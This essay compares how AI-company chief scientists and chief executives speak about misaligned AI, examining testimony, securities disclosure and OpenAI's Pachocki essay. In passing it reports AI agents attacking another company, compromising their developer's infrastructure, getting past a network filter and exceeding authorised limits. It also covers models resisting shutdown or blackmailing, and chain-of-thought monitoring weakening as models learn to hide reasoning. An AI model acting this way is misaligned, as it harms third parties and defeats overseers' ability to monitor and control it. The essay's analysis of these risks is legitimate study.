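By September 2017 the founders were arguing about who should control OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI, although they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. When Musk left the board the following February, OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's work on AI. That explanation was much tamer than the emails, but the dispute it left out was about power rather than fear of misaligned AI.

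Altman described the same quarrel in court in May 2026. He recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his cofounders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. Altman recalled that Musk said perhaps he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). The danger in this story is that Musk's heirs would control OpenAI, not that its AI would be misaligned. Altman's account may also be unreliable, because he was a defendant recalling a nine-year-old conversation with the man who was suing him.

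The other founders' testimony matched what they usually say in public. Musk spoke of "extreme concerns" about AI and predicted that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. Brockman called the technology "transformative" and said it was about "humanity as a whole" (SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*). The judge, sceptical of Musk, remarked that he was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

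Witnesses under oath have a strong reason not to lie, but they only have to answer the questions lawyers ask, and the judge had discouraged questions about AI's dangers. Emails are useful because people wrote them at the time, without knowing how things would turn out. But the public has seen mainly those that helped one side or the other. OpenAI published Sutskever's 2016 email in 2024 to show that Musk had accepted the company would become less open. Musk's lawyers wanted messages in which the founders committed themselves to a non-profit. If the founders wrote to each other about their fears of misaligned AI, neither side may have had much use for those messages.

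The emails can therefore prove what a founder told someone on a given day, but not how often he said it or whether he ever said something else. Private messages can also be insincere. In 2015 Altman wanted the support of Elon Musk, who was rich, feared AI and distrusted Google, and an email about building AI before Google did was well suited to winning him over.

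## Why might a chief scientist speak more freely than a chief executive?

The founders' emails cover too little to explain why one leader sounds franker than another. But each possible explanation makes predictions about leaders' public statements, such as when or at which company the gap in frankness should be widest, so we can test them against the four pairs of leaders.

### A chief executive speaks to everyone at once

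A chief executive has to deal with customers, politicians and investors as well as researchers, whereas a chief scientist mostly talks to researchers. Suppose a chief executive says on television that nobody knows how to control the next generation of AI. A safety researcher may admire this and apply for a job, but a bank may put off buying the company's software, a senator may ask why the law lets anyone train such a system, and an investor may sell their shares. If this explains the difference in how freely the two speak, we would expect chief executives to be vaguest when all these audiences are listening, especially about their own company's failings.

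Sutskever and Altman fit the prediction in 2023. In a co-written announcement meant to recruit researchers, Sutskever admitted that nobody could yet steer superintelligence. When a senator asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Pachocki and Altman fit the prediction less well, because in 2026 Altman told a business magazine that OpenAI had not solved alignment.

Amodei felt the pressure but still named AI companies themselves as a danger in his January essay, because of their data centres, expertise and influence over millions of users. He admitted that it was "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. He was less specific on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when he was addressing all his audiences at once. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after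 record IPO*, he talked about medical progress and his father's death from a disease that later became curable, and listed misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as risks.

Some audiences may also like blunt warnings more than this explanation assumes. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic recruits and keeps the best researchers partly by supporting regulation. When Amodei called for a slowdown shortly before the share sale, Brad Gerstner, whose firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, replied that "the market knows how to price risk", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*

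On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic was joining several share indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but evidently it didn't frighten them much.

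Amodei also has less to fear from shareholders than most chief executives. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so public shareholders can't outvote them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). His position isn't completely secure, since a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. By comparison, OpenAI's board had removed Altman once, and Hassabis worked under Google's chief executive. This may help to explain why Amodei is the most outspoken of the three, but it doesn't explain why Kaplan says less, since he is also a founder.

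### Securities law limits what executives can say

The American law against misleading investors gives a chief executive more reason to avoid reassurances than to avoid warnings. It forbids false or misleading statements to people who buy or sell a company's shares, and a statement can mislead because of what it leaves out. Suppose a chief executive tells investors that engineers can switch off any of the company's systems, but knows that one resisted being switched off last week. Investors who relied on the claim and lost money could sue. They would have much less of a case if the chief executive had said, truthfully, that the company did not know how to control its future systems.

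The rules on publicity are a better reason for silence. Before a company first sells shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO), it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator. The rules restrict how the company may "offer" its shares, so that investors rely on that document and not on hype. The SEC says that it and the courts read "offer" broadly, to include communications that might create public interest in the company or its shares. According to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), this can include optimistic remarks about how fast the company or its industry is growing. Companies may still release factual business information.

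If a company breaks these rules, the SEC may delay the sale, and some buyers may be able to demand their money back even if everything the company told them was true, according to *Communications During an IPO*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The rules can also stop a company from defending itself. *Quiet Period in a Noisy World* recounts that when they limited how the discount website Groupon could answer criticism of its accounts in 2011, its chief executive sent thousands of employees an email complaining about the press.

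The guide partly supports the idea that scientists are freer to speak. It advises lawyers to review all interviews with senior managers, but says trade-press interviews with "non-executive officers" usually raise fewer concerns. The chief executive must sign the registration statement and can be personally liable for errors in it, whereas a chief scientist who is not a director usually doesn't sign. However, Kaplan is a founder and a major shareholder, so a careful lawyer would want to check his interviews too.

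If the publicity rules explain the gap, it should be widest around a share offering. The rules can't explain the difference between Sutskever and Altman in 2023, when OpenAI was not preparing an offering, or any difference between Legg and Hassabis, because DeepMind's owner had been publicly traded for years. The explanation can be tested only at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June, filed publicly on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. The notice Anthropic (2026) published in June shows how guarded a company can be. In it, the company announced the draft, said it had not set a price or number of shares, and explained that the notice was not an offer to sell anything.

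Amodei published his September essay 44 days before the public filing. The timing may matter because the SEC generally allows statements made more than 30 days before such a filing if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from spreading later. None of his major 2026 essays appeared between late September and the listing day, although he defended Anthropic's record on X in October. He published another long essay eleven days after the listing, even though the first 25 days of trading are also a restricted period according to the guide.

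Lawyers may have influenced when Amodei published, but the Hugging Face attack explains the September date at least as well. His warnings were no milder in the months around the offering than before it. Kaplan doesn't seem to have used any greater freedom either, since none of his interviews compared above dates from those weeks.

OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June. The company said that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*. The guide warns companies not to discuss a planned offering with journalists and gives Fortune as an example of a publication that needs extra care. Altman told Fortune in September that going public would be "ill-advised". The remark may have been harmless because it discouraged investors from expecting a share sale,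 but the publicity rules do not seem to have silenced him.

### The law also makes executives disclose dangers

Anthropic's registration statement runs to 335 pages, and nearly a third of them deal with risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that:

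- Its models could resist being shut down, or even blackmail people to stay in operation.
- Misaligned behaviour could have worse consequences as models act more independently.
- If models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that people would find hard to detect or fix.
- New models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports that Anthropic said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. In the filing, Anthropic therefore names a mechanism and the worst outcome, and partly admits that it lacks a solution.

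A company has a selfish reason to be this frank. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that disclosing the risks limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens. A shareholder would struggle to claim that the company hid a danger it had disclosed. The chief executive signs the document, so the law can make an executive blunter in writing than a scientist who has no such duty.

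But an investor can't easily tell from the document how worried Amodei is. Companies routinely list many risks before an offering, and the dangers from misaligned AI appear alongside chip shortages and the cost of data centres. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger considerably. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A long risk section can still play down the danger, because a lawyer can require a company to mention extinction but can't make it sound alarmed.

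The requirement did lead Anthropic to disclose one fact early. According to Tech Trenches, the company told investors in the October filing that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. Amodei made the delay public five weeks later and presented it as a safety measure. The blogger doubts that outsiders could ever verify the delay, but believes some delay did happen, since a false statement in the filing could have legal consequences.

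Disclosure is limited as a safety measure because it protects people who buy shares, but not everyone else an accident might harm. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that a company should not be able to warn of catastrophe and then sell shares before any public authority has the power to stop it.

### Scientists can explain the danger, and can choose when to do so

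If expertise explains the gap, chief scientists should be better than chief executives at naming a mechanism, but no blunter on the other markers. Interviewers ask chief scientists how training might go wrong, and the scientists can answer. A chief executive with less technical knowledge can still mention extinction, give a date or ask for a law.

Pachocki and Altman match this closely. Pachocki explained how training can fail in new situations, and Altman was at least as plain about the result. Legg and Hassabis match it partly. Legg explained why containment would probably fail, while Hassabis knows enough to give a similar explanation but mostly didn't. Amodei is harder to fit in because he described more mechanisms than Kaplan. In his September essay, for instance, Amodei partly attributed Anthropic's own incidents to imperfect filtering of faulty training environments, and conceded that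 people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

Expertise doesn't always make people sound more alarmed. In 2011, Legg wouldn't give a precise figure for the risk of extinction because he thought nobody had a good estimate. A specialist who knows how weak the evidence is may be more hesitant than an amateur.

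How often people speak also affects who seems franker. Suppose a chief executive and a chief scientist hold identical views. The executive gives 50 interviews in a year, mostly about products, and is blunt about misalignment in 10 of them. The scientist makes only two public statements, a blunt essay about misalignment and an interview about a product. The executive has been blunt more often, but only in a fifth of the interviews, while half of the scientist's statements were blunt. The scientist therefore seems franker to anyone who judges by the proportion of blunt statements.

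This is roughly how Pachocki's single essay compares with Altman's many interviews. A person who rarely speaks can also choose a gentle setting, as Legg did by appearing on Google DeepMind's own podcast. Amodei has less need to be selective, because he can publish an essay on his own website and still give interviews.

### Some leaders were worried before they took the job

Some people become chief scientists, or found AI companies, because they already fear misaligned AI. Such people should be blunt before they take the job and stay blunt if they change roles. Legg fits this explanation, since he worried about AI safety before he co-founded DeepMind, and Sutskever chose to lead a team working on superintelligence.

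But chief executives can have the same motive. Altman published his starkest warnings months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer, so the same worry helped lead both Anthropic leaders in this comparison to their jobs. If this explanation is right, founders should be blunt in both jobs, which is roughly the case at Anthropic.

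Pachocki is the most useful case because he did not found his company. By his own account he was alarmed in mid-2023, before he became chief scientist but about six years after he joined OpenAI. He may have accepted the promotion partly because of that alarm. However, the public statements compared here only become blunt in 2026, so recent events probably influenced them more than his original reasons for joining did.

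### Are the scientists disinterested?

Chief scientists can also have a lot of money at stake, so a smaller financial interest may not explain why they would speak more freely. In May 2026, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, disclosed under oath that his shares in the company were worth about $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation*. Greg Brockman disclosed a stake of about $30 billion in the same trial.

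If money kept people quiet, those with the largest stakes should be the most guarded. OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern well. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company, yet it was Sutskever, who left a year later and had presumably earned most of his stake by then, who signed the admission that OpenAI had no solution. Brockman had a $30 billion stake and still joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence in November 2026. He certainly had a financial interest, though he may have expected that the limits would never reduce the value of his shares.

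Anthropic is the cleanest test of whether financial stakes explain who speaks more bluntly, because its chief scientist and chief executive own almost the same number of shares. Before the offering, Kaplan held about 242.4 million shares and Amodei about 240.6 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion, and Kaplan's was larger by roughly $140 million. That difference is too small to explain why Amodei warns more often and more starkly than Kaplan.

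Both men would lose from a lasting fall in the share price. Each arranged to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth about $280 million, but the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell the rest. All seven founders have made pledges to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, though these are not legally binding, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. If they honour the pledges, charities would bear most of the loss, but each founder would keep about $4 billion at the offer price.

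This shows that we can't assume a chief scientist, particularly one who founded the company, is speaking as an independent expert. Money may still have an influence, and Kaplan and Amodei might both be blunter if they owned no stake in the company.

### Does scientific training matter more than the job?

Amodei and Hassabis are researchers who became chief executives. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes Amodei as a boy interested almost entirely in maths and physics, who barely noticed the dot-com boom around him in San Francisco. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures. Altman studied computer science at Stanford but left without a degree, and made his name by founding a start-up, then investing in others.

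Training could affect how people talk about danger. Scientists learn to explain how things fail and to say what remains unknown, while people who raise money for start-ups learn to sound confident. If training matters more than the job, a chief executive who is a researcher should speak about as bluntly as the company's chief scientist. The widest gap should then be at OpenAI, the only one of the three companies whose chief executive is not a researcher.

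| Pair | Is the chief executive a researcher? | Who was blunter? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Altman | No | Sutskever, mainly because he admitted that nobody had a solution |
| Pachocki and Altman | No | Neither overall, though Pachocki was more technical |
| Legg and Hassabis | Yes | Legg on technical difficulty, Hassabis on policy |
| Kaplan and Amodei | Yes | Amodei |

The prediction is partly right. The widest gap where the scientist is blunter is between Sutskever and Altman at OpenAI in 2023, although Sutskever's bluntest text had a co-author. But the prediction implies an equally wide gap between Pachocki and Altman, and they differ less. Training also can't explain why Amodei is so much more outspoken than Kaplan, who has a doctorate in physics from Harvard. Altman had not been a researcher, yet in 2015 he explained clearly how an indifferent machine might kill everyone.

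Amodei has given a simpler reason for his own bluntness. He told Big Technology in 2025 that he had wanted to say what he thought "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful AI came closer. By this account, he became blunter because he thought the danger was nearer, regardless of his training or title.

Four pairs can't settle much. Two of them are from OpenAI, so a prediction that the widest gap would be there had an even chance of coming true by luck and is weak evidence even if correct. The explanations also overlap. Altman is the one chief executive without research training, runs the company with the most famous consumer product, and gives many interviews. Any of these could explain why he sounded different from Sutskever.

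People who change jobs offer a better test, because their training and temperament stay the same. Sutskever became vaguer about his plans after he became a chief executive, as we would expect if the job matters, though he also had a new company's research to protect. Hassabis went from chief executive to chief scientist in August 2026. If being a chief executive had made him more guarded, he should now be blunter, but so far the change is small. In October he gave a rough date for serious AI hacks, but he had made his most demanding proposal in July, while he was still chief executive.

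## What part do scientists' warnings play in company messaging?

A company's reasons for letting a scientist speak can differ from the scientist's own. Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on OpenAI's website under his job title, three days after the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra. He may have written the essay entirely out of alarm, but OpenAI still chose to host it.

### Four readings of a public warning

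A chief scientist's warning could be any of the following, or a mixture:

- Personal dissent: the scientist thinks the company is wrong and tells the public so. We would expect him to publish somewhere the company doesn't control, and the chief executive to contradict him or keep quiet.
- An agreed division of labour: the scientist talks about danger while the chief executive talks about products and benefits. We would expect the company to publish the warning, and the chief executive to praise it and then return to other subjects.
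- Preparation for a policy: the company has already decided to do something costly or unpopular, and the scientist explains the need for it first. We would expect signs that the decision came before the warning, and the company would then carry it out.
- Marketing: a system that might escape its makers must be very capable, so the warning advertises it. We would expect the warning to coincide with a product, dwell on the product's power more than its faults, and commit the company to nothing.

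Where a warning appears and whether the chief executive praises it can be strong evidence against dissent. But this evidence can't distinguish between the other three readings, because under each one the company would willingly publish the text and the chief executive would endorse it. The company's later actions are better evidence, although they may have nothing to do with the warning. A scientist can also be sincere and still serve a publicity plan he knows nothing about.

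Dissent is the easiest to recognise. David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he quit in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson then argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. His argument was recognisable as dissent because he had left the company and published in a magazine it does not own.

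Kaplan's defence of Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause is closest to the third reading, except that he was explaining a decision the company had already made. Legg's appearance on Google DeepMind's own podcast is closer to the fourth.

### Two posts on one Sunday

OpenAI published Pachocki's essay on 6 September 2026 alongside a second post about how much of the company's research AI now does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human effort, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on these agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the longer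 tasks the agents completed.

The posts came at the end of a busy week. On Wednesday Altman called the next generation of models "sobering", and on Thursday the release of Astra began. On Friday the technology analyst Ben Thompson published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). On Saturday OpenAI confirmed that some of its agents had spent two months posting on a German wiki.

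Many journalists presented the two Sunday posts as a contradiction. The Next Web wrote that the case for a slowdown had "arrived with the numbers against it". The Korean outlet Financial News, in *OpenAI at odds* (2026), described a scientist braking while his company accelerated. Kahn (2026) covered both posts in one Fortune article and opened with the acceleration. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, joked that it was "RSI day at OpenAI", referring to recursive self-improvement, which he suspected was the company's "new AGI".

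Other reports treated the essay as typical of the industry. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) noted that several prominent people in the industry had expressed similar views in recent months. A Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, called the essay consistent with "broader doomsaying" by AI executives.

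OpenAI and Pachocki disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Financial News saw a contradiction because the second post presented automated research as a way to solve alignment, but Pachocki had also written that he wanted to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment. He mentioned that OpenAI was giving this work priority over making its models better at mathematics.

Pachocki's views on speed are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pace. He stressed that he did not think greatly accelerating AI research was "the right collective action", at least in the short term. He expected it to happen anyway if the industry continued on its current path, and wanted OpenAI to stay at the front. He shared the company's goal, but hoped that everyone would pursue it more slowly than OpenAI's own figures showed the company moving.

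### Which readings fit?

Pachocki's essay is hard to describe as dissent. Altman reposted it on X and called it important. Pachocki wrote much of it as "we" and cited priorities that he and Altman had set out together. Several colleagues publicly supported him, including Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement. Carroll wrote that the industry urgently needed shared safety standards because nobody could rely on every company to slow down voluntarily.

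Pachocki may still have won an argument inside the company. According to Financial News, Altman had consistently been sceptical of calls to slow down until the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. No public evidence shows whether Pachocki helped to persuade him, and Altman may have needed little persuading after an attack by the company's own agents.

For about a week, Pachocki's and Altman's public statements fit a division of labour well. Pachocki wrote mostly about danger, and the next day Axios published its interview with an enthusiastic Altman. But by 14 September Altman was warning on X that people could lose control of the future to AI. If the two men had agreed to divide the subjects, Altman soon stopped following the agreement. They may never have agreed to anything, since a chief scientist naturally writes about research and a chief executive naturally talks about a new product.

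Pachocki may simply have been answering critics of Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that details of changes to the model's design had leaked, and that Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings about how well people could still monitor its reasoning. The essay discusses this monitoring at length. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Developers avoid training the model on what that reasoning looks like, so that training doesn't directly reward it for hiding anything there.

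Pachocki gave three reasons why the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. This is much more than a company would need to disclose if it only wanted to defend its product.

### Is it hype?

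People suspected AI leaders of exaggerating for profit long before the essay. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw the leaders' claims about imminent human-level AI as marketing spin, and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Warnings that AI might overpower humanity could also help justify that spending, since investors who believe them will also believe that AI can do skilled work such as accounting.

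Some of the evidence supports this. The essay appeared just after a major release and described Astra as "significantly better aligned" than an earlier model, which is a selling point. Investors were also eager to fund Pachocki's main worry, AI that improves itself. Richard Socher's start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million to pursue it, according to the Bloomberg report.

But the details of the essay make poor advertising. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's agents had crossed limits the company had tried to teach them, and that its best tool for catching such behaviour was getting worse. This would not reassure potential customers such as banks. Marketing may help explain why OpenAI was comfortable publishing an essay about how powerful AI had become, but it doesn't explain why Pachocki listed so many of the company's problems.

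Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, made a more careful version of the objection. He agreed with Pachocki about the dangers, but thought people might dismiss OpenAI's warnings as "just self-interested hype" because the company was so unwilling to be transparent. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI chief scientist warns no one is prepared for consequences of AI*, a copy of a BBC report, quotes his advice that the company share far more of what it was seeing. This seems right, since outsiders could check test results but can't check a researcher's unease.

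### Is it cover?

Other critics accept that the danger is real but object that the warning takes the place of action. Gina Neff, a professor at Cambridge who heads a centre for technology and democracy, complained in the BBC report that OpenAI was proposing internal AI agents to research the problems "instead of better AI guardrails, regulations, or assurance". She was partly mistaken, because Pachocki did ask for compulsory safety standards that outside auditors or governments would enforce. But OpenAI can start on the agents in his plan without anyone's permission, while the regulation depends on other people.

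A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), accused Pachocki of avoiding responsibility when he wrote that AI is grown more than designed. The commentator replied that people choose the training data, the goal the model is scored on and the method that adjusts it, and can stop the training. On this view, people may be able to control a system that nobody can fully explain. The argument is fair about responsibility but less convincing about safety, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though people at OpenAI had made all of those choices.

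The commentator also argued that international standards would protect the leading companies' position by law, because a slowdown would keep those who are behind from ever catching up. He wanted China to keep to its own pace. Standards written by the leaders could protect them, but Pachocki's version would bind OpenAI first if its models were the first to reach a threshold.

The most damaging criticism concerns lobbying. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Yet Pachocki was asking for outside audits. OpenAI could support audits and oppose a particular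 state's bill without contradicting itself, but it would then need to explain which audits it would accept.

### How the companies reply

OpenAI presented its second Sunday post as an effort to be transparent, and argued that the law should eventually require it and its rivals to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This partly answers Calvin, but OpenAI chose the measurements, and they mostly show how productive its agents are rather than how often the agents misbehave.

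Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," he said, adding that OpenAI was not alone. His answer was candid, but he gave it about seven weeks after OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Ball, who is not a chief scientist, had also published a personal essay warning that a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". He imagined agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Pachocki was therefore not the only person at OpenAI giving this kind of warning that week.

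Safety and commercial interest can be hard to separate, as a footnote in Pachocki's essay shows. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to keep the reasoning free from pressure to look good, and a secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Both reasons make sense and support the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

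Anthropic has faced the same suspicion. Amodei answered Calvin in the autumn by listing decisions that had cost his company money. This is a better reply than a promise, since people can check whether the company gave something up.

### What Mowshowitz wanted next

In his review of the essay, Mowshowitz wrote that he would feel much more confident in OpenAI if more of its communications were like the opening. He was also pleased that Pachocki had rejected the idea that AI is merely a tool, an idea OpenAI had been promoting.

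But he insisted that OpenAI act on its statements about slowing or stopping. He wanted the company to turn them into firm commitments under laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. A regulator might be able to enforce a commitment in a legal filing, unlike Pachocki's promise of restraint "as needed".

He also disagreed with the part of the plan that relies on automated researchers to solve alignment. He considers this the worst possible approach, because people would have to trust an AI's work on the problem that makes AI hard to trust. So when he asked for action, he was not asking OpenAI to carry out everything in the essay.

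### OpenAI's pauses before and after the essay

OpenAI restricted its own work several times before Pachocki wrote, and again afterwards. The first two entries below come from The Next Web. The next two come from OpenAI's own account of preparing Astra and from Axios' reporting on it.

Before the essay:

- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents have compromised its research infrastructure. It shuts down a service used in training and restores it with restrictions. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest models for release stops for two weeks.
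- 7 August: early evidence suggests that Astra may have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI moves it to more secure computers.
- 18 August: OpenAI announces the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold.
- 28 August: the large run restarts.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins releasing Astra.

After the essay:

- 20 September: an agent in a training run gets past a network filter and consults an outside chatbot. OpenAI stops the run.
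- By 25 September: OpenAI says it will pause other work with its most capable models that involves tools, including training and testing, according to the Press Trust of India.
- 28 September: Reuters relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI is shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

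The essay can't have caused the July and August measures. The late September measures came after it, but each had its own trigger, and OpenAI might have acted the same way even if Pachocki had written nothing.

OpenAI was still planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October when the essay appeared, so Pachocki was probably not preparing the public for its cancellation. He may have been preparing people for a broader policy. OpenAI had already called for shared standards among leading labs in November 2025, when it warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic, according to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025). Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become about twelve weeks after the essay. This sequence could reflect a gradual effort to build support for regulation or a reaction to a series of alarming events.

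Cancelling a release costs money, which is some evidence that the warnings were sincere. But a product that exceeds its authority could cost OpenAI a great deal in lawsuits and lost customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have cancelled the release too.

A pause can also set a company back less than it sounds. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, it gave Astra-class models 59.2 per cent less computing power and other models 17.2 per cent more. According to The Next Web, the increase offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.

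Suppose Astra-class models had been using 1,000 processors. The percentages then imply that other models were using about 2,900. Astra-class models would have lost 592 processors and the others would have gained about 500, so the total would have fallen by only a little over 2 per cent.

OpenAI saw the move of valuable computers to other work as evidence of flexibility. The restriction was meant to make Astra more secure, and it may have done so. But Pachocki was hoping for slowdowns, and pausing one model while moving its computers to others hardly slows a lab down.

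### Do people trust scientists more than chief executives?

People may be more likely to believe a company's warning if it comes from the chief scientist rather than the chief executive. For the 2018 *Edelman Trust Barometer*, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed more than 33,000 people in 28 countries. About 63 per cent considered a technical expert a very or extremely credible source of information about a company, while 44 per cent said the same of a chief executive.

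The survey predates ChatGPT, and its respondents judged job titles in general. They might trust a technical expert less after learning that he helps lead the company he is describing. Their answers also don't show whether people find an expert's warnings about a product more convincing than his praise.

An experiment suggests that people may be more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed arguments about the power of the courts to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, which would be bad for him, than when he argued for weaker ones.

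People rarely criticise their own employer's work without a reason, so Pachocki's warning is impressive if it harms OpenAI. The hype objection matters so much partly because anyone who thinks the warning helps to sell Astra lacks that reason to be impressed.

The press treated his title as important. The blog eDiscovery Today, in *No One Is Prepared for Consequences Of AI, Says OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2026), remarked that such a warning is a big deal from him, though it wouldn't be from most people. Cawley's TechRadar headline, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (2026), continues with "Even OpenAI chief scientist", which suggests that the warning is surprising coming from him.

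OpenAI had a particular reason to want a spokesman other than Altman. In April 2026 The New Yorker had published an article of about 18,000 words on his record, under a headline asking whether he could be trusted. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, thought the answer was obviously no. A reader who agreed might discount a warning from Altman but listen to the same warning from Pachocki. Whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way is unknown.

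### Did officials listen?

The immediate political response to the essay was discouraging. Two days after it appeared, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was rejecting a pause in general, and Axios does not quote him mentioning Pachocki. Bores did respond to the labs' warnings, but he used them to accuse the companies of hypocrisy.

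Pachocki had asked governments to make international coordination a top priority, and a deal that included China would remove the reason Bessent gave for not pausing. Bessent's objection is therefore only a partial answer to Pachocki, but it does show why the administration was unlikely to support a voluntary slowdown by American companies.

At least one chief scientist's warning has reached legislators directly, in the written statement Kaplan submitted to a Senate forum in 2023. But the clearest case of a politician quoting an AI leader's warning back to the industry involves a chief executive. Senator Blumenthal confronted Altman with Altman's own 2015 blog post at the hearing in May 2023.
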